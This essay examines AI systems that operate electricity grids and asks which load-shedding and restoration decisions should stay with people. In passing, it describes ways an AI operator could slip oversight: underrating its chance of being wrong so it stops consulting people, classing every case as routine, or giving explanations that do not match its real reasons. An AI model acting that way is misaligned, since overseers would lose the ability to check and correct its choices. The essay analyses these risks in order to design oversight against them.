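| What earns a reward | Average steps survived, at best |
|---|---|
| The grid is still running | 7,937 |
| Lines are lightly loaded and few are out of service | 7,486 |
| Little energy is lost in the wires | 6,705 |
| A weighted mix of low costs, few overloads, a near-normal layout and spare capacity | 4,484 |

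The mixed reward came from an entry to the 2020 contest. The entry's designers gave the reward's four parts weights of 30, 200, 20 and 3. The simplest reward worked best, probably because the others discouraged moves that looked bad at first but saved the grid later. The energy-loss agent trained slowly and ran out of time, so its result may understate how well that reward can work.

None of the six rewards gives some customers more weight than others. This omission matters less because the agents reroute power and don't choose whom to disconnect. But the contests have generally ended a run as soon as any demand goes unmet, so losing one village counts the same as blacking out the region. An agent trained this way learns to avoid shortages but gets no practice at handling one fairly. It may not even receive data on where the demand is. Agents given only the loading of each line did as well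 as those given all the data, and learned faster.

A designer could add a fairness term to the agent's reward, but these results suggest that this might make the agent worse at keeping the grid running. The alternative is to put the requirement outside the reward, as a limit the agent can't override. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) does this for overloaded lines. The agent's reward covers overloads, collapse and survival. Before each action takes effect, a separate program simulates the next step. If any line would carry more than 98% of its limit, the program blocks the action and does nothing instead.

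In a test that broke a line on the 14-substation grid, an ordinary agent survived about 50 of 200 steps. With the safety program added, it survived 158. An agent that combined the safety program with a short list of simple actions survived all 200. On a much larger grid, the ordinary agent survived all 200 steps without the safety program, so that test doesn't show that the program was necessary.

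The same design could protect people as well as power lines. An engineer could set the safety program to block any action that disconnects a particular hospital, and anyone could read the rule. But if a line is already overloaded, blocking the action may be more dangerous than allowing it, so the designer has to decide which protection takes priority.

### A language model that proposes switching

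During a preventive shutoff, the remaining lines may be unable to carry enough power to everyone. Switching off another line can sometimes help. Power divides among parallel lines according to their electrical properties, not their capacity, so a low-capacity line can reach its limit while others still have room. Switching that line off lets the others carry more.

Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, trained a language model to suggest up to three such lines on a 118-bus model grid. Their objective, in simplified form, is

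minimise cost of generation + γ × total megawatts shed

The penalty γ is the same at every bus, so cutting 20 MW from warehouses scores the same as cutting 20 MW from electrically heated flats. The objective also has no term for fire risk, because the utility has already decided which lines to shut off.

A conventional optimiser first solved example shutoffs using this objective, and the language model learned to imitate its answers. In a second round of training, the model learned to prefer plans that kept voltages closer to normal. Before training, a detailed power-flow calculation had no solution for half of the model's plans. Afterwards, this failure rate was below 10%. A small conventional neural network failed even less often, but it occasionally produced very expensive plans.

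In an ordinary dispatch program, γ is set in a file, and an official who thinks it is wrong can change it and run the program again. In this system, the language model was trained on answers from an optimiser that used γ. The model's input is a summary of which lines are out and which it may open. Changing its priorities would mean solving the training examples again with a new γ and retraining the model.

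Before using any suggestion, the software checks that it is in the right format, names available lines, stays within the limit of three and would produce a physically feasible result. Plans can pass all these checks and still leave the same district without power every time.

### Safety scores from a language model

Some operating rules are easier to express in words than in numbers. In *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to put safety first and used it to score a dispatch agent during training. They added this score to a conventional reward based on generating cost and broken limits. The simulations assume that supply meets all demand, so the reward includes nothing about which customers lose power.

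The language model sometimes scored serious violations too leniently, so experts reviewed doubtful scores and corrected either the score or the instructions. On a 30-bus grid, these corrections lowered the share of limits that the trained agent broke from 4.3% to 2.5%, but raised operating costs by about 10%. On a 118-bus grid, the share fell from 9.3% to 8.3% and costs rose by about 25%. Through their individual corrections, the experts in effect chose how much extra cost to accept for a safer grid, but they didn't write down how much a given reduction in violations was worth. Violation rates this high also show that the agent is far from ready for a real control room.

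### Several language models restoring power

Chowdhury and Li (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, come closest to giving a language model the choice of who gets power back. After a simulated outage, their system can reconnect a load, repair a line, close a switch to another feeder or start a local generator. It has 10 or 15 actions in total. An ordinary program first scores the possible actions and draws up a shortlist:

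score = 0.40 × *O* + 0.25 × *U* + 0.35 × *C*

*O* is the load that the action restores, multiplied by that load's priority weight. *U* is the amount of further load that the action brings within reach of a power source. *C* is 1 if the action restores a critical load and 0 otherwise. Chowdhury and Li chose the three numbers. The priority weights and the locations of critical loads varied at random between scenarios, so a utility would have to supply its own.

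The formula adds a bonus of 0.35 for a critical load and 0.40 for each megawatt of ordinary load with a priority weight of 1. The bonus is therefore worth 0.875 MW of ordinary load, roughly the demand of 440 to 875 homes. If someone entered the loads in kilowatts without changing the formula, the bonus would be worth only 0.875 kW, less than the demand of one home. This seemingly clerical change could move a clinic from the top of the list to the bottom. Every critical load gets the same bonus, whether it is a large hospital or a small pumping station, though larger loads score higher through *O*.

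One language model proposes several plans from the shortlist, and a program simulates each plan to check voltages and line loadings. A second language model chooses among the results. Its instructions are to prefer feasible plans, more restoration of critical sites and "stronger weighted restoration", but they include no rule for how much ordinary load to give up for another critical site. The second model therefore decides without a written rule when, for example, one plan restores two clinics and another restores one clinic and a large housing estate.

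The system restored more priority-weighted load than every other method tested. It restored 3% to 7% more than the next best method, a conventional search through possible actions, in five of the six test settings, and 31% more in the sixth. An average scenario took 26 minutes to run, which is acceptable for repairs that take hours but too slow for responding to a fall in frequency.

The scoring leaves out time. A repair counts as one action, the same as closing a switch, though a crew might need half a day for it. The results count what has power at the end, so a plan that reconnects a clinic first gets no more credit than one that reconnects it last. The system also doesn't consider how long anyone has already waited or who has a battery.

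### What changes when AI makes the choice

Much of the unfairness in power cuts comes from disconnecting whole feeders at once. Many smart meters contain a switch that can disconnect a single home, and an AI operator could coordinate thousands of these switches if communications were fast enough, which they weren't in Texas in 2021. A ventilator patient could then keep power while the rest of the street went without. The cuts could also be smaller. If an operator needs to shed 100 MW and its feeders carry 30 MW each, it has to cut four of them, or 120 MW. Choosing individual homes would avoid cutting the extra 20 MW, which supplies about 10,000 to 20,000 homes.

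But finer control also creates new choices. When a whole feeder is switched off, rich and poor neighbours on the same street lose power together. With a switch in every home, a program could use customer surveys to cut off the households on each street that are willing to pay the least to avoid an outage. Unless it were programmed to rotate the cuts, the same households could lose power in every shortage.

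An engineer can tell from a relay's setting what it will do, but nobody can list in advance what a trained neural network will do in every situation. The network can respond almost as quickly as a relay, and it chooses among hundreds of possible actions. Zetto and colleagues found that removing unusual substation layouts from the options could make their agents less successful, which suggests that the best move is sometimes one an experienced operator wouldn't expect. An operator would find it hard to approve such a move within seconds.

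Consistency can also be a drawback. When a dispatcher who tends to favour one part of town goes off shift, a colleague may do things differently, but a program applies the same weighting every time, even if the preference behind it is slight. If many utilities bought the same model, they could all repeat the same mistake.

### Explanations and records

Chowdhury and Li's system explains each choice to the operator. In one example, the explanation is that the chosen plan restored a critical load and broke no limits, while the other plans restored less weighted load or no critical load. An operator can check this against the simulation results it draws on. But a separate model writes the explanation. The model that chooses the plan returns only its confidence and the plan's number, and the second model then generates reasons that fit the choice. The explanation can therefore describe the plans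 accurately without giving the actual reason for the choice.

In the same example, before any plan was chosen, another language model had advised concentrating on buses 5 and 18 and avoiding repairs. That advice may have influenced which plans scored well, but it doesn't appear in the stated reasons for the choice. The researchers tested whether the models' answers were in a valid format, which they always were on the largest grid. They didn't test whether the explanations matched the causes of the decisions.

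A better safeguard is a record that lets an investigator repeat the decision. It would need to include the data the system received, the version of the model, every weight and instruction, the options the system considered and their scores, and the name of whoever approved the action. One expert told Wilden in October 2026 that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, but Wilden also reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab February 2026* (2026), which covered tools for managing data about network equipment, treats the ability to audit those tools as a practical requirement for engineers.

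Human decisions have often left poor records too, as they did in Texas in 2021. If an AI operator saved its inputs and options, investigators could change one weight, rerun the decision and see which neighbourhoods would have kept their power. They couldn't do this using only a dispatcher's memory.

The case for faster control is also strong. In April 2025, Spain's operators didn't have time to switch on voltage-control equipment by hand. In a storm, a program that finds a better way to reroute power can keep people from losing it, which helps them more than choosing more fairly whom to cut off. Tests of fairness-aware solvers on model grids show that a fast program can also limit inequality. The agents tested so far could act quickly and limit inequality only if their designers included customers in the agents' inputs and in their rewards or constraints.

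## Which decisions should an AI operator leave to people?

An AI operator that reroutes power better than the control-room staff can prevent some shortages altogether. That skill gives it no special standing to choose who loses power when a shortage comes anyway. The argument for leaving that choice to people has four premises:

1. The choice distributes serious harm.
2. Informed people disagree about how to distribute it.
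3. When both of those are true, a legitimate body should settle the matter.
4. There is time to ask that body, or there was time to ask it beforehand.

If all four hold for a decision, the AI operator should carry out the body's answer instead of working out its own. The argument fails for any decision where at least one does not hold, which includes most of what a grid controller does.

### Harm that falls on someone

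Australia's dispatch program sets new targets for power stations every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year. Nearly all of these calculations shift output between plants and leave every customer connected, so consulting a minister about them would benefit nobody.

Small effects that add up are harder to classify. An hour without power is a nuisance for most households, but a program with slightly unequal penalty weights cuts off the same district for that hour in every shortage. Anyone testing for serious harm therefore has to consider a year of decisions together as well as each one separately.

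A rule about which decisions to leave to people should also cover decisions that risk an outage, not only deliberate disconnections. If an AI operator runs a line close to its limit, and this adds a 1% chance that 50,000 homes lose power, the expected number of homes cut off is 500, the same as if it had deliberately disconnected 500 homes.

### Disagreements that data can't settle

Engineers who disagree about whether a line will overload in the next ten minutes can often settle the question with a simulation, and an AI operator may well be the best judge of it. Data can't settle whether to restore power to 50 homes that have waited three days before 1,000 homes that lost it an hour ago. A disagreement is about values if it would remain even after both sides accepted the same forecasts and numbers.

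Surveys don't give an AI operator a neutral starting point, which is a problem for the objection that it could find out what people value and apply it. British households wanted far more compensation for a power cut than they would pay to avoid one, so whoever chooses the survey question largely determines the result.

Even if an AI system reasoned about fairness better than most officials, that would be hard to verify. Researchers can score a grid agent by how long the simulated grid survives, but scoring its fairness requires a standard of fairness, which people disagree about. A family that has spent a night without heat also has reason to want a decision-maker it can question, take to court or vote out. The AI system can still present its reasoning to the body that decides.

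### Whose answer counts

A body can legitimately decide a value question if the law gives it that question, it has to give reasons, and the people affected can challenge its decision. Different questions therefore belong to different bodies. In Britain, for example, a minister sets the level of a long rota of power cuts, and network companies only operate the switches. The shift engineer is the wrong person for an AI operator to ask whether to exempt a hospital, even if the engineer can answer quickly.

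Sometimes people disagree about which body has the authority to decide. The American dispute over coal plants is partly about whether the states or the Energy Secretary may decide. An AI operator can't resolve such a dispute, and it should follow the order in force and leave the argument to the courts.

The most uncomfortable objection to leaving these decisions to people is that they have used this kind of discretion badly. Indian state governments, for example, steered electricity towards constituencies that were about to vote.

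The evidence from India is a good reason to limit what officials can decide case by case and out of public view during a shortage, but a weaker reason to stop them from setting general rules. An official who fixes the order of the blocks a year ahead doesn't know which evening a shortage will come or which block will be next in the rota, so there is little to gain by favouring one town. An AI operator can also discourage later interference by requiring any manager who wants to spare a particular street to give a name and a reason, and keeping a record of both.

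Replacing people with a model trained on their past decisions wouldn't remove the bias either. In Tallahassee, areas that sent few repair requests waited longer after Hurricane Michael. A model trained on those repair records would probably make such areas wait longer too.

An AI operator that follows a legitimate body's rules will also follow its bad ones. If a minister ordered it to black out a town to punish it for how it voted, the safest response would be to stop, alert the regulator and leave a named person to operate the switch. Refusing to act would give the AI much less power than choosing a different town to black out.

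### Time to ask, and the cost of waiting

Delay can cause the collapse that load shedding is meant to prevent, as it nearly did in Texas in 2021. In simplified form, it is worth asking a person when

*q* × *G* > *D*

Here *q* is the chance that the person would give a different and better answer, *G* is the harm that answer would avoid, and *D* is the expected harm from waiting for it. Suppose frequency is falling, and one minute's delay adds a 2% chance of a blackout that leaves 1,000 MW of demand without power for ten hours. *D* is then 2% of 10,000 MWh, or 200 MWh. If a dispatcher has a 10% chance of finding a choice that avoids the equivalent of 50 MWh of harm, *qG* is only 5 MWh, so the AI operator should act without asking. On the afternoon before a planned rota of disconnections, *D* is close to zero, so even a small chance of a better answer justifies waiting an hour.

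People should fix the waiting times for each kind of decision in advance, rather than let the AI operator work them out. *G* depends on how much one household's loss counts relative to another's, and *q* is in effect the system's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. A system that overrates its judgement will set *q* too low and stop asking people.

The fourth premise can also be met by asking people beforehand, which is mostly how it is met in an emergency. Relays depend on this entirely, and some data centres have similar arrangements. Utility Dive describes Emerald AI, a company whose software passes utilities' requests for lower demand to data centres. The utility sets the largest reduction, the shortest notice and how often it may ask, and the data centre sets minimums that protect its critical work. The software then acts within those terms. Households have nobody to negotiate such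 terms for them, so a public body has to do it.

Better forecasts also give an AI operator more time to consult people. Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026) reports that Open Climate Fix, a British start-up, halved NESO's solar forecasting errors, saving £30 million a year in reserve costs. If staff can see a shortage coming the day before, they can publish a rota of power cuts instead of cutting supply suddenly.

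### When approval becomes a formality

Asking a person helps only if that person could say no. People who work with a reliable machine tend to stop checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that needed a response. Those with an aid that usually gave warnings caught only 59% of the events it did not flag. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges in front of them were correct.

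Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

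None of these people were grid operators, who train on simulators for rare emergencies, so the size of the effect in a control room is uncertain, but conditions there don't look favourable. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed the control room of TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, and describes staff working across many separate systems while safety margins narrow. TenneT's GridOptions tool recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines, and the operators decide.

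Suppose an AI operator makes 200 proposals in a winter and ten are wrong. If staff accept wrong advice as often as the students did, they would approve six or seven of the ten. The review would still stop three or four errors, which may make it worthwhile, but the record would misleadingly show that people decided all 200 proposals.

Utilities could guard against these errors by sending staff fewer questions, so that each one gets proper attention, and by asking them to choose before they see the system's recommendation. They could also plant wrong proposals in drills and measure how many the staff catch. In a later experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer of these errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy, which is a reason to put one person's name on each approval instead of a team's. If staff have only twenty seconds to approve an action, the honest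 course is to record it as the AI operator's decision and make sure someone authorised it beforehand.

Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) warns companies about both overconfidence and a lack of trust in AI. It also lists loss of staff skills as a possible unintended consequence. A human operator who has approved an AI's switching plans for five years may not be able to write one when the AI fails.

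### Cases the rules did not foresee

Published rules can fail in situations their writers did not foresee. In 2021, the Texas list of critical sites left out many gas wells, so an AI operator that followed it would have repeated the mistake of cutting power to them.

A program could also notice the mistake by comparing each feeder's customers with recent records. It might find that a load-shedding block contains a gas compressor, or a school that opened as a shelter yesterday. Other signs that a rule no longer fits are a conflict with another rule, a grid state that the designers never simulated, or an effect opposite to the one intended, as when a load-shedding order deepens the shortage.

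An AI operator may notice a problem without having the authority to fix it. If it could depart from a rule whenever it judged a case to be new, its discretion would grow with every unusual case. It could also avoid ever asking people for a decision by classing every case as routine. Auditors should therefore sample both the cases it flagged and the ones it didn't.

### Four groups of decisions

These arguments suggest sorting an AI operator's decisions by how much time there is, whether the harm can be undone, whether someone with authority has already approved the action, and how new the situation is. The sorting below is a proposal, not an established standard, and no regulator has adopted it.

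An AI operator should first check whether people have already authorised the decision. It should not make any decision that would change a rule about who bears harm, however much time there is. If a decision only applies a rule, the system can act, but it must tell someone at once if its choice cuts off or restores customers' supply. If the decision departs from a rule, or no rule fits, the system should ask a person and wait for an answer.

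| Group | When it applies | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | The action follows a fixed setting, or affects no customer's supply | Relay action; routine dispatch; demand forecasts; rerouting within approved limits |
| Act and report | A rule says who is next, and a person can still step in | Choosing the next block in the published order; dropping a reserved block after a sudden failure; reconnecting an undamaged section |
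| Propose and wait | The action departs from the rule, no rule fits, or the harm may be permanent | Departing from the published order; choosing between two repairs; re-energising a line that may be damaged |
| Never decide | The action changes a rule about who bears harm | Changing exemptions; altering a penalty weight; setting the level of rationing or the reliability standard |

Relay action belongs in the first row, even though a relay can cut off a hospital, because nobody can respond within 150 milliseconds and people have already chosen which feeders to disconnect and at what frequency. If a learning system picked the feeders afresh each time, it would act just as fast, but people would not have authorised its choice in advance.

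Reversibility has to refer to the harm a decision causes, since nearly every switch can be closed again. Restoring power doesn't undo the harm to a patient whose ventilator stopped. Re-energising a line takes a second but can itself cause harm, as on Maui in 2023, when a broken line started a fire as it was re-energised.

Penalty weights can change without anyone editing them. Retraining a model on new examples or switching a data file from megawatts to kilowatts may shift how the model trades one district against another. Either change belongs in the last row if it alters who loses power. The AI operator can point out an unreasonable result, calculate the effect of a different weight and send the figures to the people responsible, but a named person should make the change.

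Decisions that are urgent, new and irreversible all at once are the hardest to assign to either people or the AI operator. A utility could give the AI a narrow emergency mandate for these cases. The AI would have to take the smallest action that prevents a collapse, follow the published order wherever it can, tell someone immediately, and hand back control after a set time. People would have approved the mandate, but not the particular choices made under it. Some of those choices would turn out badly, as some of a human dispatcher's would.

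Consultants and laboratories have proposed sorting AI systems by risk. In a response to Ofgem, Frontier Economics (2026) proposes judging each use of AI by its "combination of uncertainty, authority, scale and consequence". *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory paper by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), also assesses uses of AI by their consequences. Both approaches classify each use as a whole. But a single AI operator would make decisions in the first three groups and encounter decisions in the fourth on the same evening, so it needs a rule for each kind of decision.

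### One winter shortage

Suppose the region with 1,000 MW of demand has a rota on the British model. Eighteen lettered blocks draw 50 MW each, four of them reserved for sudden failures, and protected sites draw the other 100 MW. The next blocks in the published order are H, J and K.

At 14:00, the AI operator forecasts that demand will peak at 1,000 MW the next evening and that supply will be 950 MW, with a one-in-five chance of 900 MW or less. It can make this forecast alone but can't decide to cut power in the region, so it sends the figures to the duty manager, who has legal authority to order rota power cuts, and asks how many blocks it may disconnect. The manager authorises up to two at a time between 17:00 and 23:00. The system publishes the likely times and saves the forecast, the question and the manager's answer.

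While checking the blocks, the AI operator finds that a leisure centre in Block J opened that morning as a shelter for 80 people whose flats had flooded. The centre isn't on the list of protected sites, and the AI can't add it. It gives the manager the option of sending a mobile generator or disconnecting Block K before Block J. The manager chooses the generator, so the published order doesn't change.

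Block H loses power at 17:00. At 17:42 a 50 MW generator fails, and the AI operator disconnects Block S, one of the four reserved blocks, within a minute. It doesn't ask first, because the manager's limit and the standing rule for sudden failures already cover this, but it reports what it did. If it had been too slow, the relays would have acted instead.

Block J is due to take over from S at 18:45. At 18:10 the generator for the shelter is stuck on an icy road. The AI operator asks the duty manager whether to go ahead with J, and warns customers in J and K that they may be next. After fifteen minutes without a reply it tries the deputy, but both are dealing with the failed plant and neither has answered by 18:40.

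Waiting is safe for the grid, because S is already off and supply matches demand, but it keeps the people in S without power. The network company foresaw that some questions would go unanswered, and months earlier it approved a default with the regulator. Under this default, the AI operator should skip a block with an open safety question, take the next letter, and give the skipped block the following turn. So K loses power at 18:45 and S comes back on.

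People chose the default when they had time to think, and it applies in the same way to every block. It may still be wrong on the night it is used, because someone in K could be in more danger than anyone in the shelter. An AI operator that weighed the shelter against the households in K might have made the same choice, but nobody could have predicted what it would do the next time.

The generator arrives at 19:15 and the deputy clears J five minutes later. Demand falls to 950 MW at 21:30 and 900 MW at 22:30.

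| Block | Off | Back | Unserved energy (MWh) | What authorised the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 17:00 | 20:00 | 150 | The published order, within the manager's limit |
| S | 17:42 | 18:45 | 52.5 | The standing rule for sudden failures |
| K | 18:45 | 21:30 | 137.5 | The default for an unanswered question |
| J | 20:00 | 22:30 | 125 | The deputy's answer |

The AI operator reconnects each block in stages to avoid a surge in demand. One of J's feeders trips as soon as it goes live. Trying again might work, but it might also send current through a damaged cable, so the system leaves the feeder off and asks for an engineer.

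Two faults now need repair, and each would take two hours. The damaged feeder serves 300 homes. The other fault has cut off 40 homes, one of them with a registered ventilator patient. Counting homes alone puts the feeder first. The AI operator sends the dispatcher both options, with the number of hours each group would wait, and asks whether anyone has checked the ventilator's battery. The dispatcher learns that it will last until morning and sends the crew to the feeder. If nobody had replied, the crew would have started with the feeder under the company's usual rule, and the system would have passed the patient's address to the emergency contact on the register.

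The next morning, the log shows that L is the next letter, that K's customers had 35 minutes' warning instead of a day's, and that two calls went unanswered. The company may decide that it needs a third person on duty, or that temporary shelters should go on the protected list. If the AI operator had failed during the evening, staff would have needed a printed list of blocks and enough recent practice to use it.

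### How existing rules compare

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding rule on this subject. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is meant as a safety component in managing the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Stopping a grid controller halfway through load shedding could be more dangerous than letting it finish, so the stop function would have to return control to relays and prepared lists.

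These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026) moved the start date for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists critical infrastructure among the uses affected. The Act generally exempts systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. A utility that installs a control system in 2027 and keeps it for twenty years may therefore avoid the duties for a long time.

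The Act is also stronger on oversight than on fairness. As adopted in 2024, it requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's rights, and it gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Neither provision covers critical infrastructure, so a household in Block K couldn't use the Act to find out why K went before J. It is unclear whether a program that only ranks repairs counts as a safety component.

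In Britain, Ofgem's guidance sets out good practice but adds no binding rules to companies' existing licence conditions. It recommends human oversight from the earliest stage. For AI that controls physical equipment, it suggests guardrails that keep the system in a safe state and training so that staff can recognise a malfunction and intervene. It also recommends records that explain the basis of decisions, and a way for users to escalate a decision that looks wrong or biased. These measures would support the sorting above, but the guidance doesn't specify which decisions a company should keep for people.

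Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) records the view that "AI should support decisions, not make them." Participants in that July workshop were discussing investment, where there are months to decide, and Ofgem notes that the findings aren't its policy. If a grid's AI operator had to wait for a person to decide while frequency was falling, the region would black out. The workshop's other advice, to match the amount of oversight to the risk, applies better to grid control.

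Britain is still developing its policy. The government's *Review of AI deployment in the electricity networks* (2025), which set the terms for an independent inquiry, mentioned the prospect of autonomous grids. The inquiry's report, Lucy Yu's *AI deployment in electricity networks* (September 2026), has four areas of recommendation, one of which is clear governance for increasing autonomy. The energy ministry took evidence until 6 November on its *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), including on where the sector needs clearer regulation. According to SmartestEnergy's *Ofgem issues call for input on AI* (2026), Ofgem has separately asked companies how they check that their AI systems work safely and fairly, and whether they need more guidance.

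American state regulators have started by asking utilities what AI they use. Arizona opened an inquiry in March 2026, as the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) announced. Walton reported that New York went further on 17 September, ordering gas, water and electric utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose their policies and procedures, which the regulator will compare with common governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that reports are due twice a year and that the first were due within 60 days, or by mid-November.

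New York defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A literal reading could include an ordinary dispatch program and its penalty weights. But an inventory only shows that a system exists and doesn't limit what the system may decide.

In North America, NERC's mandatory standards require certified operators to staff the desks that run the transmission grid in real time. An AI system can't hold the certificate, so a person remains responsible. However, a certified operator who accepted every AI proposal within seconds would still meet this rule. The standards also require transmission operators to have plans for manual load shedding that minimize overlap with the feeders that relays disconnect automatically.

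Regulators could close much of this gap by collecting slightly more information than they do now. For each system in its inventory, a utility could list the decisions the system makes alone, those it reports, those that need approval, and what happens when nobody replies. It could also name the body that authorised each one. Blank entries for that body would show where a program was making choices that nobody had approved.
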